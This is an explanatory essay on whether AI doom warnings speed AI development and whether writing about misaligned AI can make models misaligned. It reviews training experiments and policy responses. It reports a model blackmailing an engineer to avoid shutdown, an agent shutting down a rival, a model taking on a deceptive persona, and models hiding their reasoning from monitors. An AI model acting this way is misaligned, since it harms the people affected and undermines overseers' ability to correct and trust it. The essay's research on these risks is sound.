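The evidence from governments is more mixed. In April 2023, a month after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in AI development, Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. The announcement emphasised building up Britain's own AI capabilities as well as safety. Within months the taskforce had become a safety body, now called the AI Security Institute, so the warnings that spring probably explain the change of purpose better than they explain the original funding. Berger told Smith that such institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so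 governments may also get less research than their budgets suggest.

Critics agree that warnings attract money but think it goes to the wrong place. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point to $336 million from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, and to Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists fund together. They argue that imagined catastrophes draw resources away from present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. That may be true of some government budgets, but without the warnings Coefficient might well have spent the money on its other main causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

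### The letter to Roosevelt

The best-known case of fear attracting money to a dangerous technology began with a letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that uranium might make an atomic bomb possible, and feared that Germany would build one first. Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that a Berlin institute was repeating American work on uranium. The son of a senior German official was attached to the institute, he wrote. Einstein also asked, rather indirectly, for research money (Library of Congress, 2020).

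Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee on uranium. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, he approved the research because he could not risk letting only Hitler have such bombs. The committee's first grant was just $6,000.

The German programme "never came remotely close" to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. The forecast that Germany might get one was therefore a false alarm, or at least the American project did not prevent a German bomb, since the Germans failed before the Americans had built a weapon. But the warning helped lead the United States to build the atomic bomb. By 1945 Szilard feared that the United States would use it, and he circulated a petition among the project's scientists. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'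 *Virtual Tour*.

The Nuclear Museum considers Einstein's letter to Roosevelt vital, but Wellerstein doubts that it changed much (*A bomb without Einstein?*, 2014). Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission, and by early 1941 his committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. The push came from Britain, whose MAUD Committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The committee sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them so, and late in 1941 the science administrator Vannevar Bush took over the work and sped it up.

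Wellerstein is more convincing about the letter, because the American project stalled for over a year after it. Fear still mattered. The British work began after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned in 1940 that Germany might already be developing a bomb. But the Americans had feared a German bomb since 1939 and spent little on building their own until somebody persuaded them that a working bomb would be ready in time for the war.

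### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders used the same comparison. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Musk whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The emails became public through OpenAI's blog posts and Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

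Fear of Google's AI company, DeepMind, also made OpenAI's founders think they needed more money. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside Google's spending and wanted to announce $1 billion. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff. OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched.

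Altman was asking for support from a rich man who already feared AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger whether or not he felt it. Musk's emails are better evidence of real fear. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, though he was one of the donors who would have to pay.

Early on, in January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted also told Musk that giving powerful AI away could increase the danger. OpenAI research director Ilya Sutskever replied that the organization could become less open as it got closer to building such AI, but that sharing its science would help it recruit in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

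Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Its main argument is less about beating a rival than about having access to the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic (2026) repeats its long-standing view that effective safety research requires close contact with these systems. In practice this means building them, so the argument for safety research has also become an argument for spending on AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. In You's analysis, this spending is now growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

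### Fear of falling behind

In 2026 politicians and officials used similar arguments to ask for public money. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, warned on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag* reports that he asked for more public funding and for companies to share data. He also wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. In his report, he counts 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

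The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a speech that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". She also pointed to seven planned computing centres where European companies could train advanced models (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

Snabe's argument is less like Szilard's than his deadline makes it sound. He mostly wants hospitals, farms and factories to use AI, and he said the race was not just about building the largest model. The deadline also seems hard to check. If Europe spends the money and prospers, the warning will seem to have worked, and if it falls further behind, Snabe can say that it spent too little. He chairs the industrial company Siemens, which could benefit from public spending on industrial AI, though that doesn't make him wrong.

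Ten days earlier, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had warned of dependence on China. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes their investigation, which began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because these were cheap and nearly as good as the best models. No American open-weight model offered the same performance for the price.

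Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees proposed a national initiative to develop American open-weight models with public computing power. The committees' 12 recommendations also include banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). These bans would help American developers even without a subsidy by removing their cheapest competitors from part of the market.

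Snabe's report and the committees' report show how fears of falling behind could reinforce each other. If the US government pays for new models because it fears China, European officials will have another lead to worry about. The two nations in Merton's example arm against each other in much the same way. Both reports only make recommendations, so they don't yet show that such fears have brought in money.

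### Did the people who warned about AI speed it up?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another term for advanced AI.) His argument needs four premises:

1. People who feared AGI said that it was close and would change the world.
2. Founders, investors and officials believed this but did not slow down.
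3. Their belief brought AI companies money and power sooner than they would otherwise have had them.
4. Faster development left less time to make AI safe.

The first premise is plainly true. Marcus adds that the forecasts were badly exaggerated, and in the summer of 2025 he could find hardly any field in which language models worked on their own. That assessment is now out of date. By September 2026, according to Scripps News, Anthropic's model Claude was carrying out 26% of the company's research and development from a general instruction to a finished result, with people mainly reviewing the work. But Marcus's argument doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, because an accurate forecast that AI will soon be very powerful should attract at least as much money as an exaggerated one.

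There is good evidence that some founders responded to warnings by building AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known predictor of AI doom, had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The evidence about governments is weaker. Marcus writes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to let him use its AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", but Hegseth could also have wanted the technology because he had seen what it could do.

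The usual reply is that somebody else would have built advanced AI anyway. The OpenAI emails partly support this. By early 2016 Google was paying the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year, and Facebook had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million. Both companies had plenty of commercial reasons to want good AI researchers, regardless of warnings about extinction.

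But the reply gives better reason to think that advanced AI would have come eventually than that it would have come just as soon. Google had a chatbot in 2021 but did not open one to the general public until 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. If Altman is right about DeepMind, warnings also influenced some of the developers who would supposedly have built AI anyway. People worried about safety also did some of the most important technical work. At OpenAI, Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger language models and helped to work out scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with a model's size, data and computing power. Those laws gave companies a reason to expect that spending more would produce better AI.

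Defenders of the founders also say the founders changed how companies build AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with making sacrifices for safety and having a relatively strong safety culture, though Mowshowitz considers that culture inadequate and has mixed feelings about how good the company's models are. Both sides could be right, because the founders may have made AI arrive sooner and also made it safer. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the founders' methods lower it by 3. The founders then reduced the overall risk only if they brought advanced AI forward by less than 18 months.

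### Evidence that could settle it

Historians estimate how much one group mattered by looking at how close the next group was to the same result. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein quotes the American physicist Ernest Lawrence on the discovery of fission in Germany. Philip Abelson was about to discover it too. Lawrence thought the Americans would have found it within weeks even if the Germans had kept it secret, so secrecy would have gained the Germans very little.

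Researchers could do the same for the main advances in AI since 2015. For each advance made by a company founded out of fear, they would estimate how much later a company with ordinary commercial motives would have made it. A typical gap of a few weeks would mean that the worried founders had barely sped anything up, while a gap of two years would strongly support Marcus. The researchers would need internal research records, because the time a competitor took to copy a published result doesn't show how long it would have taken on its own.

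Dates could also help separate the effect of public warnings from the effect of good products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before the open letter calling for a pause. If investors' private memos show that they decided to spend more during those four months, the letter can't have been the reason. This would not test whether earlier warnings influenced OpenAI's founders, though, and without those warnings the company might not have existed to release ChatGPT.

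Finding out whether worried founders build AI differently would require comparing their companies with similar ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how companies divide their computing power. If Meta and Google published a figure calculated the same way as Anthropic's 6%, a large difference would be some evidence that founders matter. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic maintained its share even when that meant releasing a model later than a competitor.

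The founders may also have influenced their rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on when its models would need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that November, so it would take internal emails from OpenAI and DeepMind to tell whether they were responding to Anthropic or to the government.

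## Can writing about dangerous AI make AI systems dangerous?

A forecast about AI could also fulfil itself without persuading any founder, investor or official. The language models behind chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which predicts how AI will behave. Merton's rumour came true because depositors believed it and emptied the bank, but a prediction that AI systems will deceive people might come true just because companies train the next system on text that includes it.

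Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, urged AI companies in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) to test for it and to act quickly if they found it. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he noticed that today's models misbehave in ways that look suspiciously like what people had predicted online. Those people may have been right, researchers may find only the faults they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. Turner thought the mechanism was probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

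### How text could become behaviour

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model processes a large share of the internet and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To predict well, it has to learn how people and characters of many kinds talk and act, including the computers in science fiction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds on the view that a chatbot's character draws on the personas learned this way.

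Later training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. But this training can't cover every situation, and where it leaves a gap, the model may do whatever its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. For example, a message telling an AI that it is about to be shut down could resemble the opening of a kind of story common in that text, and the model may continue it the way those stories usually go.

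### Four small models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 550 billion tokens of training text. The models differed mainly in what that text said about AI:

- The unfiltered model got ordinary text, including whatever people had written about AI.
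- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This was about 9% of the text, which they replaced with repeats of the rest.
- The third model got ordinary text plus invented documents in which an AI chooses a harmful option. These made up about 1% of its training text.
- The fourth got as many invented documents in which an AI chooses the good option.

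The invented documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Invented documents matched 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether any effect went beyond the situations in the documents.

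The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful, or misaligned, option. In the last two columns, the models had gone through later training and had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after later training | Held-out, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (unfiltered) | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
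| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect of the four original treatments, and that effect persisted after later training. The bad examples raised the rate by only 6 percentage points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. After later training, the model given bad examples behaved better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

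The bottom row is less reassuring. It comes from an extra model that received the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, and a tenth as many. That model chose the harmful option far more often, and was still worse than the unfiltered model after later training. So bad examples can do lasting damage in a small model, but the effect depends heavily on when the model gets them, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

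Some of these figures are also hard to interpret because random guessing would pick the harmful option half the time. A rate of 45% or 51% may mostly mean that a small model could barely tell the options apart. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an option because of its position in the list. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so this bias pushes a model's average towards 50%. It might explain part of the gap between 45% and 31%, but it can't explain rates as low as 6% or as high as 67%.

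The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disaster forecasts either. The filter removed optimistic articles about AI as well as pessimistic ones, and the added documents described AI systems misbehaving rather than arguing that they might. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000, and tested it with multiple-choice questions because models this small can't carry out realistic tasks.

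### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment that tried the documents on a stronger model, similar to o4-mini, which could reason through problems step by step. After pretraining, one copy got about 340 million tokens of the good documents, a second got as much of the bad ones, and a third got neither. All three then learned to solve mathematics and coding problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

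On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly performed similarly. The copy trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In conversation, both generally did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. All three averaged about the same when they had to carry out tasks.

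OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AI in them chose. If so, a gloomy essay about AI could be harmless or even slightly useful as training data. But OpenAI tried only one set of documents at one stage of training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### What Anthropic inferred about blackmail

The best-known claim about a real product concerns Anthropic's Claude. In one Anthropic test, a model running a fictional firm's email finds that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

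*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) concluded that this behaviour came largely from pretraining and that later training had failed to correct it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own, using tools.

The researchers had three main pieces of evidence. First, they took a model that blackmailed in 65% of runs and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. The rate fell to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Second, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as would be expected if later training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and left other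 AI characters much as pretraining had made them. Third, more of the usual later training slightly reduced misbehaviour, which counts against the theory that this training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail.

The link to science fiction is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from such stories, but they don't report training a model without them. Good stories improved Claude's behaviour, but that doesn't show that science fiction had made it worse. Claude could also have learned blackmail from fiction about people, such as crime novels in which cornered characters use someone's secret against them.

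News coverage mostly left out the uncertainty. Leistner (2026), in the Euronews article *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, keeps some of it by opening with the statement that Anthropic thinks it has found the reason. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour "through multiple layers of analysis", which makes the science fiction theory sound much better tested than it was.

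To test it, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, filtering stories and essays about hostile AI out of one model's training data, then give both the same later training and run the blackmail test on each. The filter would have to keep neutral and positive writing about AI. Otherwise, the test would measure the effect of knowing little about AI in general, which is the problem with Tice and colleagues' filter.

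### A drop in the ocean

Critics told the AI Futures Project that writing like its scenario *AI 2027*, which includes an ending in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone, might help cause such a disaster. The project responded in 2025, before any of the experiments above, with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Its main argument is that later training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Claude mostly behaves like the polite assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is not typical of text on the internet.

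The group also cited an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more on a difficult task after training on fake documents that described it as a cheat. Fairly simple later training removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project expects later training to matter even more as companies spend more on it. It worries that rewarding AI for completing hard tasks will teach it to pursue success and power, whatever documents it was trained on.

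Newer research gives this argument some support. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the model picked the charter's choice 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when they changed 2% of the examples, about 160, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, though the model's answers still endorsed the charter when it was asked about it. If so few later examples can override that much text about good behaviour, they can probably override text about bad behaviour too.

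Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations also improved behaviour well outside the subjects used in training. Kutasov and colleagues had similar success training on conversations in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas. A fairly small set of these conversations cut misbehaviour in three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22% to about 1%.

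But the AI Futures Project was too quick to dismiss the gaps in later training. David Spies, a reader, objected in the comments on its blog that an AI may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that its later training doesn't cover. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about blackmail the following year. Baines and colleagues found that text can partly fill such gaps. When their worked examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%.

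The second argument is that any single piece of writing is "a drop in the ocean" of training data. Suppose a scenario is 40,000 tokens long. Tice and colleagues added bad examples equal in length to nearly 140,000 such scenarios throughout training, and these did little harm. A smaller set added at the end, equal to about 12,500 scenarios, did more harm. People also write articles and arguments about a famous scenario, but they would have to write an enormous number to reach those amounts.

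The argument is weaker for text that describes a particular model. Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from Anthropic's own research into deception. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. A transcript in which Claude deceives its makers gives a later Claude a much more specific example to copy than a film about a murderous computer. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project attributes a similar concern to an expert.

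### Silence, filtering or good examples

None of this is a good reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Thousands of stories about hostile machines already exist, so one writer's silence would remove only a tiny share of the text. It would also remove the benefit of the warning, since people are unlikely to prevent a danger that nobody mentions. Martin Randall argued in a comment on Turner's post that silence would make sense only if training on human writing were safe as long as nobody had ever written about misaligned AI. But people already have, in works such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Turner doesn't want silence either. After Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked for a disclaimer, Turner added a note telling readers to change how companies train AI, not what people say.

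Researchers who publish transcripts of misbehaving models have more reason to be careful, because their text is specific and they can often ask AI companies to leave it out of training. The same applies to anyone who publishes detailed accounts of how companies monitor their models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that an AI that hadn't seen these accounts would have to work out for itself how to evade the safeguards, and would be more likely to make a mistake and be caught.

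Filtering out everything about AI is harder to justify. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered the rate of harmful choices after later training from 34% to 28%. Adding good examples to unfiltered text lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to 7%. A model that knew almost nothing about misaligned AI would also be less useful to people studying how to prevent misalignment. Companies could instead keep stories about hostile AI in the training text and label them as bad examples, which might help a model recognise similar unlabelled stories.

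Good examples seem to be the best of the three options, but they don't replace good later training. They lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests of general ability. Their content also seems to matter a lot. Tice and colleagues tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it didn't help. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained why the AI behaved well. OpenAI's results suggest that even documents closely matched to a test may do little to improve behaviour in realistic tasks.

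Good examples also depend on people being able to write about the danger. Many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers, or seizing power, and decides against it. The researchers based these scenarios on books, blog posts and interviews about how AI could go wrong, including *AI 2027*.

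## What this means for estimates of the risk from advanced AI

Most people who write about how AI could go wrong hope that somebody will read it and prevent the disaster. If they are right to hope, a catastrophe is less likely than their warnings suggest, and it is tempting to conclude that published estimates of the risk are too high. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The people who could prevent a catastrophe hear the warning.
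2. They act in time.
3. What they do works.
4. The published estimate does not already allow for their response.

A warning makes the world safer if people hear it and respond in time with measures that work. But this is a reason to lower a published risk estimate only if the forecaster did not already account for that response.

### Politicians have heard the warning

By 2026 warnings about advanced AI had reached many people with the power to act on them. Millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, have read the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Members of Congress at a roundtable began by discussing chatbots and government data and ended by voicing fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). In July more than 1,300 employees of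 leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP (2026), a Washington think tank. In September Bernie Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton and two others to brief senators of both parties privately for an hour (*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, The Next Web, 2026).

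Fewer of them believe it. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed him. President Trump ruled out any slowdown and called the fear of AI going rogue "a hoax" (Al-Ahed News' *Trump, US Tech Giants Sign Pact to Stop AI from Going Rogue*). Vance takes the danger more seriously. But when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

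People may also believe the warning without making it a top priority. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports.

### Whether they are acting in time

The main federal response so far is an accord that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to put a board committee in charge. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

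The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and none of its four commitments requires anyone to slow down. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though the two countries had just agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

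Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation are capped at $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These laws should make it harder for companies to hide problems, but they do much less to make companies fix them.

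Three bills in Congress would go beyond disclosure by creating a federal regulator and letting the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI improves, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, or in June 2028 if Congress passed it in December 2026.

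That may be too late. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He may well be wrong about the date, but on his forecast the bill's strongest powers would take effect at about the same time as the systems they are meant for arrive.

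Companies could slow down without a law, but each has a reason not to go first. Mowshowitz notes that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Agreeing to slow down together could expose companies to antitrust suits. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press. The suit may fail, and even if it succeeded, it would not stop a government from ordering a slowdown. Meanwhile, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing one.

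### Whether the response works

The evidence that existing safeguards would hold is weak, and part of it has got weaker as models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers meant to block dangerous requests (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

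The higher rating came partly from tests designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one test, several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent (ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that is little evidence of whether the response works, and the risk will not stay low if capabilities keep growing.

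Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's newest model considered that it might be in an alignment test, so good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

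Some of the response works. The training that cut Claude's misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to about 1% is a narrow success. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let outsiders look for problems by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

Outside audits reassure only people who trust the auditor. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. The personal ties are real, but METR has been willing to embarrass the company. Besides the October review, METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

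### Slow, visible and reversible

In the best examples of warnings that worked, people had time to respond. Governments had 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole over Antarctica was visible by then, and the ozone layer is now slowly healing. The harm from leaded petrol developed just as slowly, but it was invisible, and governments took half a century to act. The PHP flaws left almost no time to respond, but a patch was available within a day of the leak.

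Several of the conditions that Schubert thinks make sleepwalking more likely seem to apply to AI. It is developing quickly, nobody has a fix for misalignment, and the worst outcomes would be irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an AI that had taken control from people would presumably not give it back.

The comparison with ozone is more encouraging on visibility. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, AI agents got into or tried to breach websites belonging to US federal agencies, the Australian government and the UN. These incidents helped bring about the September accord. They may persuade people whom forecasts did not, as the visible damage of the Antarctic ozone hole did. But a misaligned AI, unlike the ozone hole, might learn to avoid detection.

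### Two forecasters who agree about the danger

Two forecasters can agree on the risk from AI with and without a strong response, yet publish very different estimates because they disagree about how likely that response is. Suppose both think the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% without a strong response and 6% with one. If the first gives a strong response a 20% chance and the second gives it 80%, their overall estimates are about 25% and 11%.

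| | Chance of a strong response | Calculation | Published risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 30% | 25.2% |
| Second forecaster | 80% | 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 30% | 10.8% |

The first sounds much more worried about AI, but is only more worried about governments and companies.

Both numbers already include the effect of the response, so discounting them for it again would count it twice. Someone who took the 10.8% to be the risk without a response, and then allowed for an 80% chance of a response that cuts the risk by four fifths, would get 3.9%. That is lower than the 6% that both forecasters think would remain if a strong response were certain.

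### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known disagreement of this kind comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various risks. They forecast, argued in teams and forecast again. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, at the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

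Tournament participants forecast what would happen and weren't told to assume that nobody would respond. In principle, their forecasts therefore take everything into account, including the response, so the claim that published estimates leave it out doesn't apply to them. Some participants may still have forgotten to allow for it.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggested that unstated assumptions about the response explain part of such gaps. The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. Suppose both groups agreed on the risk without a strong response, but the experts gave such a response a 20% chance and the superforecasters 80%. Even if the response removed the danger completely, the experts' estimate would be only four times as high. To explain the whole gap, the superforecasters would need to be about 90% sure of such a response, and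 both groups would have to put the risk without one at 3.75%. That is possible, but the whole gap would then have to come from a big difference in optimism about politics.

A follow-up study makes it much less likely that the groups differ because they expect different responses from governments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. If both groups thought AI equally dangerous without a response, and the worried group saw a 20% chance of one that removed the danger completely, the sceptics would need to be 99.5% sure of such a response to reach their estimate. That much confidence would be unreasonable, so the two groups must disagree mostly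 about the danger itself.

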